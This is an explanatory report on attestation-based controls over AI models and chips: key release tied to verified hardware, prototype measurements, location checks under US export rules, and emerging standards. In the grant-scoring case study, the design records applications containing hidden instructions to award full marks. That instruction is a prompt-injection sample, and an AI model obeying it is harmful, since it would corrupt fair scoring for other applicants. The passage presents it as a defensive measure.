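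The method does not restrain anyone who already has the unencrypted weights, which normally excludes a cloud operator but includes the developer that trained the model. In the example of the 1,024 accelerators, a regulator could hold the key to the approved copy, and the developer could still load its own copy on other machines. To prevent that, the training cluster would have to release the finished weights only in encrypted form, or the accelerators would have to require permission. Petrie and Aarne suggest a version of the second option, in which firmware needs a periodic licence and auditors renew it only after seeing evidence of compliant use.

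The key's holder also cannot take the key back after releasing it. A broker can refuse to release the key the next time the program starts, but a program that has already decrypted the model keeps running until someone stops it.

### What the prototypes measured

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) continued Mithril Security's work with the institute and presented a proof of concept for a hardware-backed list of everything that went into a model. Mithril Security's *AICert v1.0* describes a tool of this kind, which takes the inputs to a training job, such as the configuration file for the fine-tuning program Axolotl, and produces a card that links their hashes to the finished weights. A TPM then signs the card. Mithril Security lists measurements of the start-up firmware, the operating system, and the code and data, but does not list GPU firmware. Petrie and Aarne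 describe a similar system from the company EQTY Lab that uses keys from both the processor and the GPU.

An AICert certificate establishes only which files were used to train a model. Mithril claims that AICert lets companies prove they did not train on copyrighted material, but someone still has to examine the files to confirm that.

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, extended the idea to signed cards for datasets, models and single answers. Their system ran on Intel processors without a GPU. They chose hardware attestation over zero-knowledge proofs because the proofs take so long to compute. In earlier work, training and proving logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use, took 72 seconds for one pass over about 262,000 records. *Laminator* suits small classifiers but has no good way to handle datasets too large for the protected memory.

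Schnabl and colleagues ran safety benchmarks on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They used only CPUs and reduced the weights to 4 bits each to save memory. The auditor uploads encrypted test code and questions, the developer uploads encrypted weights, and neither sees the other's material. The enclave publishes the result with hashes of the model, code and questions. When a user later sends a prompt, the reply comes with an attestation that links it to the model and its test result.

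The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, while an ordinary Nvidia L40S GPU running the same model at 16-bit precision produced 202. Every 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives 21.7 times, which matches the ratio between the processor without an enclave and the GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a GPU, since the enclave itself roughly doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a GPU with confidential computing could reduce the overhead to about five times.

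*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) did use such a GPU, a single H100 attached to an Intel protected virtual machine. It signs statements about whole operations, for example that one model is the quantized version of another or that a model achieved a certain score on a test.

PAL\*M has to verify training data that programs read in random order from a disk the operator controls. It hashes each record as the program reads it and multiplies the hashes together, so the reading order does not affect the result. For example, toy hashes of 5, 7 and 11 multiply to 385 in any order, which leaves a remainder of 94 after division by 97. Each record's hash also covers its position in the dataset, so the operator cannot swap two records unnoticed.

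The table gives the times for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column compares the extra time with the time the task took without PAL\*M.

| Task | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, data in memory | 268.30 min | 268.81 min | 0.2% |
| Quantization | 773.84 s | 812.92 s | 5.1% |
| Knowledge test (MMLU), data in memory | 7.73 min | 7.93 min | 2.6% |
| Knowledge test (MMLU), data on disk | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 12.6% |
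| Chat sessions with 50 prompts in total | 227.02 s | 256.19 s | 12.8% |
| One prompt | 14.54 s | 43.31 s | 198% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report lower percentages because they divide the extra time by the new total time. Even so, two of these tasks slightly exceed the "<11%" that their abstract gives for common operations, and the figure for the single prompt is 66 per cent.

Nearly all the extra time for a single prompt went into hashing the model, while producing the attestation took about a second. A service doesn't have to repeat the hashing for every request. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) hashes the model once, at start-up.

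PAL\*M took about 27 seconds to hash 15 gigabytes of weights. At that rate, the 397-gigabyte model from Nvidia's speed test would take around 12 minutes, though this is a rough extrapolation and hashing several files in parallel should shorten it. The delay would matter little for a service that runs for weeks, but it would be noticeable in one that starts extra servers whenever demand rises.

None of these measurements involves a model spread over several GPUs, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave proofs of distributed training to future work. They checked their protocol with a formal verification tool, but assumed that the virtual machine had already established a session with a genuine GPU. They also exclude physical attacks, including swapping the GPU. Ansari's *Beyond Training* rates twenty mechanisms for governing models in use and finds none adequate against a deployer with the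 resources of a state.

Some commercial services already publish what they run. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an Intel protected virtual machine. Microsoft gives users a verifiable policy listing the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message). Schnabl and colleagues compare their published software images with Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple devices and lets outsiders inspect its software.

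### Refusing a job in a cluster

The software that assigns jobs to machines is the natural place for an automated check, because it already decides what starts. Confidential Containers, an open-source project, runs each container inside a protected virtual machine and lets only listed containers start. Imamura describes the mechanism:

1. The host, meaning the operator's software on the server, takes a policy file that lists the hashes of permitted containers. When it launches the virtual machine, it puts the policy's hash in a register that the processor will include in its signed report.
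2. The host passes the policy to a program inside the virtual machine. That program checks the policy against the register and starts only the containers on the list.
3. The verifier compares three things with their expected values: the virtual machine's measurement, the policy's hash, and the container hashes in the policy.

A dishonest operator could supply a policy that permits everything, along with a matching hash. The program inside the virtual machine would accept the policy, but the signed report would contain that hash, and a key broker that compared it with the expected one would withhold the model key. The check therefore depends on both the program and the broker.

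A container with unencrypted weights needs no key, so the broker cannot block it by withholding one, but the orchestrator can still reject it. Kubernetes lets administrators install admission controllers, programs that examine each request to start a job and can reject it. An operator could use one to require a signed manifest and a recent attestation result for every job.

Workload identity systems apply a similar rule to connections. Under SPIFFE, an open standard, an identity server checks the machine and the program, then issues the program a short-lived certificate. The server can use a TPM to check the machine. Storage that holds the weights can then refuse any program without such a certificate.

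The cluster's administrator can switch off either of these controls, so a regulator that distrusts the operator would want the key broker outside the cluster. The orchestrator's check would then mainly save time by rejecting unsuitable jobs early. For a job across 128 servers, the broker should also wait for all 128 results before it releases any key. Otherwise, 127 servers could decrypt the model and then sit idle because the last one failed.

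### When the model no longer matches its hash

Developers often change models after testing them, and any change to a file produces a new hash. One alternative to matching hashes exactly is a signed chain of derivation. Each link records that a protected machine took a file with one hash, applied a named operation and produced a file with another hash. This works better for some kinds of changes than for others.

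Quantization is the step best suited to a chain of signed statements, because it is a defined computation. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, an enclave quantizes the full model, hashes both versions and publishes a signed statement that links them. PAL\*M did this on a GPU, and it took 39 extra seconds in a job of about 13 minutes.

The chain proves where the new model came from, but not that the old test result still applies to it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 4-bit model in the enclave answered 51.4 per cent of the questions correctly and the 16-bit version 58.9 per cent, although the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that auditors could test the small version while the developer deploys the full one. This is riskier than testing the full version and deploying the small one, because the deployed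 model may be capable of things the tested one was not.

For automated benchmarks, testing the exact version that will run is simpler. PAL\*M's MMLU test took about eight minutes, less time than the quantization. A chain is more useful when the evaluation needs weeks of work by human experts.

A check that hashes only the original model file can miss a fine-tuned adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour without changing that file. Duddu and He hash the base model and adapter together. PAL\*M can also sign a statement of which model, dataset and settings produced a fine-tuned version, which adds almost no time. But Ansari warns in *Beyond Training* that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. A chain of signed statements is therefore a reasonable substitute for an exact hash match only if the policy names the datasets and methods it permits, and any other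 adapter needs a new test.

Changing a system prompt means writing a different text, so there is no derivation to prove. Duddu and He include the prompt in the attestation for each answer, so a verifier can compare it with a list of approved prompts. Many prompts contain details such as the date, which would change the hash every day. The list should therefore hold the hash of the prompt template, with a rule for what may fill its blanks.

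If the weights arrive after launch, the processor's first measurement covers only the program that loads them. Schnabl and colleagues had to load the weights this way because large files in the starting image take up too much of an enclave's memory. Their program hashes the weights on arrival and puts the hash in a later attestation. The verifier can still check for an exact match with the expected hash, provided it knows that the program hashes everything it loads. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture is a general tool for such measurements.

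The weights could also change in memory after the program has hashed them. *AttestLLM* (2025), a design for models on users' own devices, rechecks a random selection of layers at regular intervals. Suppose an attacker alters one layer of 32, and each round checks four layers and detects any alteration in them. The chance that the attack goes undetected for *t* rounds is (1 − 4/32)^*t*, or about 7 per cent after 20 rounds.

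Frequent updates make exact matching difficult, because somebody has to approve every new hash before the service can restart. A chain of certificates could keep a service running between full evaluations, but it would need a limit on its age or length, since fifty small updates can add up to a very different model. The verifier also has to trust the hardware and software behind every link. If researchers find a flaw in one of the protected environments, the certificates it signed and all the later links that depend on them come into doubt.

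Imamura points out that a developer might also run many tests and show only the certificates with favourable results. An acceptance policy should therefore name the tests it requires, with their settings, and reject a model that lacks a certificate for any of them.

### A worked case: scoring grant applications

A public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications has reason to keep the model and its scoring rules secret, because applicants who knew them could write to please the model. A rejected applicant, on the other hand, may want to know whether the agency used the declared model on the complete application. Bicakci's design, which nobody has yet built or measured, tries to satisfy both:

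1. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a manifest with the hashes of the model, scoring rules, prompt template and serving software, and enters it in a public log.
2. When an application arrives, the agency hashes the original file. It then converts the file to plain text, records anything suspicious, such as hidden instructions to award full marks, and hashes the converted text.
3. A protected machine loads the model and the rules. An outside verifier compares its attestation with the manifest.
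4. The model scores the application. Before releasing the output, the machine signs a bundle with both hashes of the application, the measurements, the time and the output itself.
5. The agency adds the bundle to a second log that would reveal later changes. A human panel reviews the bundle alongside the application and makes the funding decision.

An appeals board can then confirm, without needing to see the weights or the rules, that the approved model and rules produced the scores, that the hash in the bundle matches the file the applicant submitted, and that nobody altered the output afterwards. These checks do not show whether the rules are fair or the scores are right.

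The conversion to plain text happens outside the protected machine. If an insider dropped a page during the conversion, both hashes would still be genuine, and the board could detect the omission only by repeating the conversion from the original file.

The published hashes could also reveal some of what the agency wants to hide. Imamura notes that a hash conceals its input only if nobody can guess that input. Model weights can't be guessed, but scoring rules might fit on a page, and an applicant with a leaked draft could hash it and compare the result with the published hash. Adding a long random number to the rules before hashing them would prevent this, as long as the agency shared the number only with the auditor.

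The agency in this design also writes the manifest that outsiders use to judge it. Bicakci considers this a conflict of interest and would prefer an independent body, such as a regulator or a standards organisation, to keep the manifest.

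## Location checks under export controls, 2025 to 2026

The first hardware claim about AI chips that governments moved to require was the chip's location, a simpler claim than a model's hash. The United States restricts exports of advanced accelerators to China, but smugglers route them through other countries. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual route. A company imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment can contain from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable.

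A smuggled GPU would pass a check of its identity and firmware, because it is genuine and can run approved firmware, so verifying its location requires separate evidence.

### What a fast reply proves

Satellite positioning does not work well for this purpose, since the signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake. Researchers have instead proposed timing a message. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. If signals travel at speed *v* and the round trip takes time *t*, the distance *d* to the chip has an upper limit:

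*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 200,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,000 km of the landmark. If the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip cannot be in China, because even the southern island of Hainan is roughly 1,900 km away.

The result is the chip's maximum possible distance from the landmark. Cables take detours and equipment adds delays, so the chip is usually much closer than this limit. An operator can make a chip look farther away by slowing its reply, but cannot make it look nearer, so the landmark can repeat the test and keep the shortest time. Using several landmarks narrows the area further, because the chip must be within the limit of each one. A cautious verifier would also assume a speed of 300,000 km per second, in case the owner has a radio link that is faster than fibre.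 At that speed, the same 10 milliseconds allows a distance of up to 1,500 km.

The landmark sends a nonce that the chip has to sign, as in GPU attestation. Without the signature, an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur could answer while the GPU sat in Shenzhen, some 2,500 km away. The computer could still forward the nonce to Shenzhen and wait for the signed reply, but the extra trip would add at least 25 milliseconds over fibre.

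Signing also takes time. The PAL\*M prototype needed about a second to produce an attestation, and with a one-second reply the chip could be up to 100,000 km away, more than twice the circumference of the Earth. A practical design needs a faster reply, such as a short tag made with a key that the chip and the landmark already share. Like other forms of attestation, the method fails if someone extracts the chip's private key.

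A smuggled chip with no outside connection will not reply to a location check, but neither will one that is switched off, in a crate or behind a firewall. If 1 per cent of the 1,024 accelerators in the earlier example are out for repair, about ten will not reply on an ordinary day. A location check can confirm that a chip is in a permitted area but cannot show that it is in a forbidden one, so any rule has to set how long a chip may go without replying and who must then account for it.

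The equipment is fairly cheap. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A demonstration with H100s used servers on Google's cloud, so some landmarks could run on existing machines.

### The Chip Security Act

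Members of both houses of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House bill's stated purpose is for the Secretary of Commerce "to issue standards with respect to chip security mechanisms" (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The 2025 text from the House Select Committee on the CCP defines such a mechanism only as one that works through software, firmware, hardware or physical security. It also includes the sponsors' argument that detecting smuggling better could allow looser export controls and larger shipments to partner countries.

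Later drafts gave the Commerce Department more options and more time. A redraft in the House Rules Committee's files added examples of acceptable mechanisms: audits at the customer's site, certifications by a US-headquartered company that it can account for its chips, and location checks using timed messages, or "pings". An August 2025 amendment, also from the House Rules Committee (2025), extended the deadline from 180 days after enactment to a year.

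The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031, excluding spending by chip companies. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the Senate had added the Act to its version of the annual defence bill. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to keep the Act in the final package. Congress had not yet passed that package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

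*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the Act's March version, which leave most of the technical questions to the Commerce Department. Rehman disclaims any legal experience.

| What the March 2026 text requires | What Commerce would have to specify |
|---|---|
| A "chip security mechanism" on exported chips within a year | Which mechanism to use, and whether the chip itself must sign anything |
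| "Reliable verification" of whether someone has diverted a chip | How precise the check must be, how often it runs and how many errors are tolerable |
| A report to Commerce when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted | What counts as a failure, and how long an owner has to repair the mechanism |
| No duty to keep records of each chip's location and user, though Commerce may do so | Whether to keep the records, and who may see them |

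The first row matters most for a technical standard because site audits alone could satisfy the definition, without any evidence from the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists "company attestations" among the bill's options. These are a company's statements about its inventory, not the signed evidence that a GPU produces, which is also called attestation.

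Rehman objects that "periodic" audits could give an owner time to move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrive, and recommends random or short-notice visits. The timetable is another concern. If the Act became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027, but chips might not need stronger ones until late 2030, because Commerce would have two years from enactment to assess them and up to two more to require them.

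### Fleet Intelligence

In late 2025, TRT World reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that can estimate where its GPUs are. The software, which customers could choose to install, relies on the GPUs' confidential-computing functions and on the delay in messages to servers that Nvidia runs.

The resulting product, Fleet Intelligence, has been generally available since May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that an open-source program on the customer's server reads operating data from the GPUs and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. The program has read-only access and works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but offers cryptographic attestation only for the last two. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the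 system combines this data with message delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites.

The tool's lack of attestation for Hopper is a weakness, since H100s can sign reports and researchers have used them to demonstrate location checks. Without a signature from the GPU, a dishonest operator could presumably alter the program and send invented data for H100s that had left the building.

Installing Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool was optional for customers until late 2026. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions in Congress the next day about chips reaching China. Nvidia said the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", as quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export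 controls a day before Huang's testimony*. BIS is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, or about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. Most of the covered GPUs probably belong to customers who chose to install the tool, which a smuggler would have had no reason to do.

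According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia's announcement did not give a start date or explain how the company would establish location in an audit. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* adds that Nvidia disclosed no penalty for customers who refuse. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites in person after delivery. These checks give it some evidence that does not depend on the software.

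Customers may accept the tool for commercial reasons. Richard Rudometkin works for International Computer Concepts, a US supplier with customers in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) that his company would install the tool if promising to do so helped customers get approval for GPUs. He also worried that another layer of compliance would take up the time of honest customers who had already been vetted.

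### When the chip is in the right place but the customer is not

A chip in a permitted country would pass a location check even if it were being used by a company that may not buy it. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips could apparently rent them in South-East Asian data centres.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November, tries to close this gap. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.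 It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s at 16,000 units each. If the 1,024 accelerators in the example were H100s and all served a Chinese company, they would total about 16.4 million units, more than a third above the threshold.

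The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that share work over a network, so splitting a job between linked sites would not avoid it. Two unconnected providers that each rented 700 H100s to the same customer would each supply only 11.2 million units. Unless BIS finds another reason to count them together, the customer could avoid the threshold by splitting a job between them, a practice that already limits the use of cloud records as evidence.

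The rule also applies to chips that a data centre already has. If the centre starts to provide restricted computing above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. Centres that were doing so before the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence. A check at delivery cannot detect a later change in how the chips are used, but a check before each job could, if it had reliable information about the customer.

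A chip cannot show who owns the company renting it. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how data centres vet their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. If a data centre refuses to provide enough information, that counts as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before shipping. To automate the check, the data centre operator would have to turn these records into a signed claim and combine it with the hardware's evidence. The claim would be only as reliable as the operator's investigation of its customer.

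The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that export controls did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, and had backed a bill to extend its authority. The bill passed the House in January 2026 but stalled in the Senate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Nvidia says it is applying the rule worldwide and supports a law to confirm it.

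### Back doors, cost and trust

China's cybersecurity regulator asked Nvidia in 2025 whether location features could serve as back doors, meaning hidden ways into a system. Nvidia denied it, saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025).

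Transformer replies that timing a message does not require a back door or a kill switch, and does not reveal the chip's exact position or the data it processes. That is true of the timing method, but a foreign customer may still object to Fleet Intelligence, which sends operating data to Nvidia, an American company. The customer can read the code of the program that runs on its own servers, but has to trust Nvidia about what happens to the data afterwards.

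The objection becomes stronger if a failed check can stop a job. Under the March version of the Chip Security Act, a failure leads to a report to the Commerce Department. If a key broker instead refused to release a model's key to any chip without a recent location result, a network fault or a US government decision could keep a foreign company's service from starting. The customer would then have much the same reason to worry as if the chip contained a kill switch, even though it would not.

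In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could implement the measures. Newsroom America notes that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account. The November announcement is better evidence, because Nvidia is unlikely to require a tool it considers unworkable. It shows that determining approximate location is feasible when customers cooperate. The tool has not been publicly tested against owners who tamper with it.

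In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman opposes the bill on commercial grounds. He voted in 1998 for strict export rules on satellites, which encouraged foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts. He fears that AI chip buyers will also turn away from American suppliers, and points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite comparison fits export bans better than location checks, because a check does not prevent a sale to a permitted customer. If the sponsors are right that checks would allow larger shipments, the checks could even increase sales. But neither side has evidence of how many customers would switch suppliers because of a location check alone.

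### One vendor's tool ahead of an open specification

Nvidia requires location evidence from some customers, although no standards body has yet specified what that evidence should contain. In the terms of RFC 9334, Nvidia makes the attester, vouches for its keys as the endorser, and runs the verifier. BIS, as a relying party, receives conclusions from the company that sold the chips. Nvidia has a conflict of interest that an independent verifier would not have, because it could lose a customer if it finds that chips were diverted.

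Fleet Intelligence reports only on Nvidia's accelerators, so a data centre that also uses other manufacturers' accelerators needs other tools for the rest. If AMD and Google each built an equivalent, the operator would need three tools, and an auditor would have to compare three definitions of an acceptable location. The EAT format has a claim for a device's coordinates, but a delay check produces a maximum distance from a particular server, measured by that server.

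The wording of the Chip Security Act could strengthen Nvidia's position. The March text limits the first requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Software that already runs on 100,000 GPUs meets that condition more easily than an unwritten specification. Commerce could still require location results in an open format that includes the landmark's position, the shortest round-trip time, the chip's signed identity and the time of the check. Other companies could then run landmarks, and an auditor could recalculate the distance without relying on Nvidia's conclusion.

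## Standards bodies turn to AI platforms, 2025 to 2026

Nvidia could set its own definition of location evidence partly because no standards body had defined it. Several organisations published standards or drafts on AI platform security in 2026, and their wording determines how much a buyer or regulator can rely on them. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement for conformity and "should" marks a recommendation. An annex labelled "informative" contains explanation or advice but no requirements.

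### ETSI's requirements for an AI platform

The most formal of these documents is ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), a technical specification from one of Europe's official standards organisations. It covers the servers and clusters that train and run models in data centres and at smaller sites near users. Its requirements and recommendations divide as follows:

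| Subject | What a platform must do | What ETSI only recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Use secure boot | Give each accelerator its own root of trust and start-up code that nobody can alter |
| Model integrity | No specific check before use | Verify the model before deployment and before it answers requests |
| Isolation | Process models and data in isolated environments, and keep tenants out of each other's share of an accelerator | Separate tenants in hardware, and protect the link between processor and accelerator |
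| Encryption | Keep models and datasets confidential in storage and in transit | Allow only a designated accelerator to decrypt a model |
| Records | Log events that involve models and data, and restrict access to the logs | Prevent changes to the logs, and offer a signed bill of materials for models |

ETSI requires secure boot but not remote attestation, which it mentions only in informative annexes and as an example of how to meet the start-up requirement. Secure boot makes a device reject unsigned software, but it does not show outsiders which software the device accepted. A cluster could apparently meet every mandatory requirement without ever sending a signed statement to the government agency in the 1,024-accelerator example.

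ETSI introduces the specification as defining the platform's components and their interfaces, but puts those definitions in informative annexes. The annexes list 15 internal connections and seven interfaces for applications. One connection would carry measurements from the accelerator's root of trust to the remote attestation software, the path a verifier would need most. ETSI describes the internal connections as advisory and "not testable", and lets vendors combine the components as they like.

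ETSI changed "shall" to "should" for these components in March 2026, two months before publication, and recorded no reason in the change history. Its announcement of the specification also describes the requirements as mandatory and the components and interfaces as recommended (ETSI, 2026). Because the interfaces are not binding, two conforming platforms may be unable to work with the same verifier.

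One annex describes how a processor and an accelerator could set up a protected environment together:

1. An administrator requests the environment, and the management software checks that the administrator has permission and that enough capacity is free.
2. The host, meaning the server's main processor and its software, measures and sets up its own side.
3. The host asks the accelerator to do the same, and the accelerator returns its measurements.
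4. The host verifies them, using local or remote attestation.
5. If the policy calls for encryption, the two sides agree on a key.
6. The host reports that the environment is ready.

Nvidia's existing start-up sequence is similar. The annex's written steps do not specify a format for the measurements or what the host should do if verification fails.

### A bill of materials for models

A model bill of materials is a list of what went into a model, like the list of components some software companies supply with a program. ETSI suggests it could record the model's structure and accuracy, the training and test data, and the pre-trained model the developer started from. One example also includes the organisation that ran the tests.

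The annex on this subject comes closer to a pre-deployment check than anything in the mandatory text. Its suggested uses include checking a model's integrity before deployment and enforcing a security policy on how the model is used. In the example job, the orchestrator could reject any model whose bill of materials lacked a test result from an approved evaluator.

An application produces a proof by sending the information to the platform, which hashes or signs it and returns a manifest. The manifest protects the information from later changes but does not show that it is true. A developer who submits a false test score would get valid proof that the platform received it. Imamura's design and PAL\*M, described earlier, avoid this weakness because the protected environment runs the test before it signs the result.

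ETSI leaves the manifest's format out of scope and acknowledges that the format needs further research and standardisation before bills of materials for models can be widely used. It also warns that a detailed bill could help attackers choose their methods, and proposes dividing the entries into public and private parts. A regulator would presumably need access to both.

### Devices made of many attesters

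The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026) covers devices that have to combine several sets of evidence, such as a server with eight GPUs, which has at least nine. The group released it for public review on 31 March 2026 and warned readers not to design products from it.

The draft asks for a model of each device that lists its components and how they connect. It distinguishes the components that appear in the evidence from those the system finds when it lists its own parts. A verifier could compare the two. If a server finds eight GPUs but the evidence covers seven, one GPU has not attested. The comparison would not reveal a GPU that the server had been altered to ignore, so a verifier that does not trust the operator would still need a list of components from an outside source.

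A class identifier applies to every device of one model, while an instance identifier applies to a single device. If the 1,024 accelerators in the example are the same model, one file of reference values with class identifiers could serve them all. To count them, the verifier also needs 1,024 different instance identifiers. Otherwise, an operator could present several fresh reports from one GPU as reports from several GPUs.

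The Trusted Computing Group explains how trust reaches the key that an application uses:

1. The manufacturer of the root of trust signs a statement that the component is securely built into the platform and protects its own attestation key.
2. The root of trust signs evidence about the firmware that will do the measuring, including how that firmware protects its key.
3. The firmware signs evidence about the application and the application's key.

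In NIST's key-release example, the broker encrypts the model key for a key pair that the workload created. Without evidence for that key pair, the broker might give a program outside the protected environment access to the model.

The draft sorts composite devices into eight patterns, including devices that aggregate evidence from their parts, devices with a verifier inside and devices with several top-level attesters. Today's combination of an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU seems closest to the pattern with several top-level attesters, since each chip's evidence depends on a different manufacturer. A verifier inside the server would reduce the number of messages sent to the agency, but the agency would then have to trust that verifier too.

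The draft also covers consistency between verifiers, including redundant verifiers and reproducible results. If Nvidia revoked a firmware certificate at 9:00, a verifier that updated at once would reject a GPU with that firmware, while one that updated at 10:00 would accept it for another hour. If an operator spread 1,024 checks over several verifiers to save time, the result for each GPU could depend on which verifier handled it. An auditor would need the original evidence, the reference values, the policy and the time of the check to reproduce a disputed result.

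The Trusted Computing Group accepts that automation cannot establish all of this trust. Some of it depends on design reviews, factory audits and physical security.

The group's 2026 guidance on the TPM's connection to the processor also concerns physical security. When the TPM is a separate chip, someone with access to the motherboard may be able to read the messages between the two chips, or change them so that the TPM records good measurements for bad software. The general remedy is to encrypt and authenticate the messages, which makes an attack with a simple probe much harder but would not stop a laboratory that can open the chips.

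### NIST's demonstration

The 2026 NIST draft by Bartock and colleagues describes step by step how a model key is released, but it is a demonstration, not a standard. Its prototype runs an encrypted model on sample health data, and the draft presents this as one possible solution. One of the three authors works for Intel, which also runs the verifier in the example. NIST accepted comments from 29 May to 13 July 2026.

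The draft shows engineers how to make a model key depend on attestation, but it does not require any particular design, so a regulator could not use it to decide whether a cloud operator conforms.

The draft also asks companies to disclose patents that anyone following the guidance would need to use, and to license them free or on reasonable terms. A mandatory check would need similar assurances, because otherwise a patent holder could charge every data centre that had to perform it.

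### MITRE's check every minute

A server that passes its check at nine o'clock may be running altered software five minutes later. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, propose to repeat the check for as long as the workload runs. Their public review draft, dated May 2026, comes from MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for government agencies, and two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary. It divides the evidence into three layers:

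- **Platform:** whether the hardware is genuine, its firmware is recent enough and its debugging functions are off.
- **Image:** whether the operating system, containers and model files match an approved list.
- **Runtime:** whether the core of the operating system remains unaltered and the programs behave as expected.

Runtime checks happen every 60 seconds by default, and operators can change the interval. A server that sends nothing for two intervals (two minutes by default) counts as failed. The draft also recommends letting the party that receives the results request a check at any time. If any layer the operator has activated fails, the whole machine loses its trusted status. Unusual behaviour at runtime can trigger an alert instead, so that operators can learn what is normal before they enforce a rule.

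Frequent checks make false alarms a much larger problem. The 128 servers in the example job would undergo 184,320 rounds of checks a day, or about 5.5 million in 30 days. Keeping false failures to an average of one a month would require a rate of no more than about one in 5.5 million rounds. Spina and colleagues recommend replacing a failed machine and attesting the replacement from the beginning, so one false failure could interrupt a training run across all 128 servers. Operators would probably check such jobs less often or rely on alerts.

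The draft also recommends revoking keys after a failure so that the workload "effectively becomes inert". This works for keys the workload has to request again, such as those for stored data, but it doesn't disable a model that the server has already decrypted. The framework lets the party that receives the results block traffic, and a regulator would need to ensure that someone outside the operator's control could do so.

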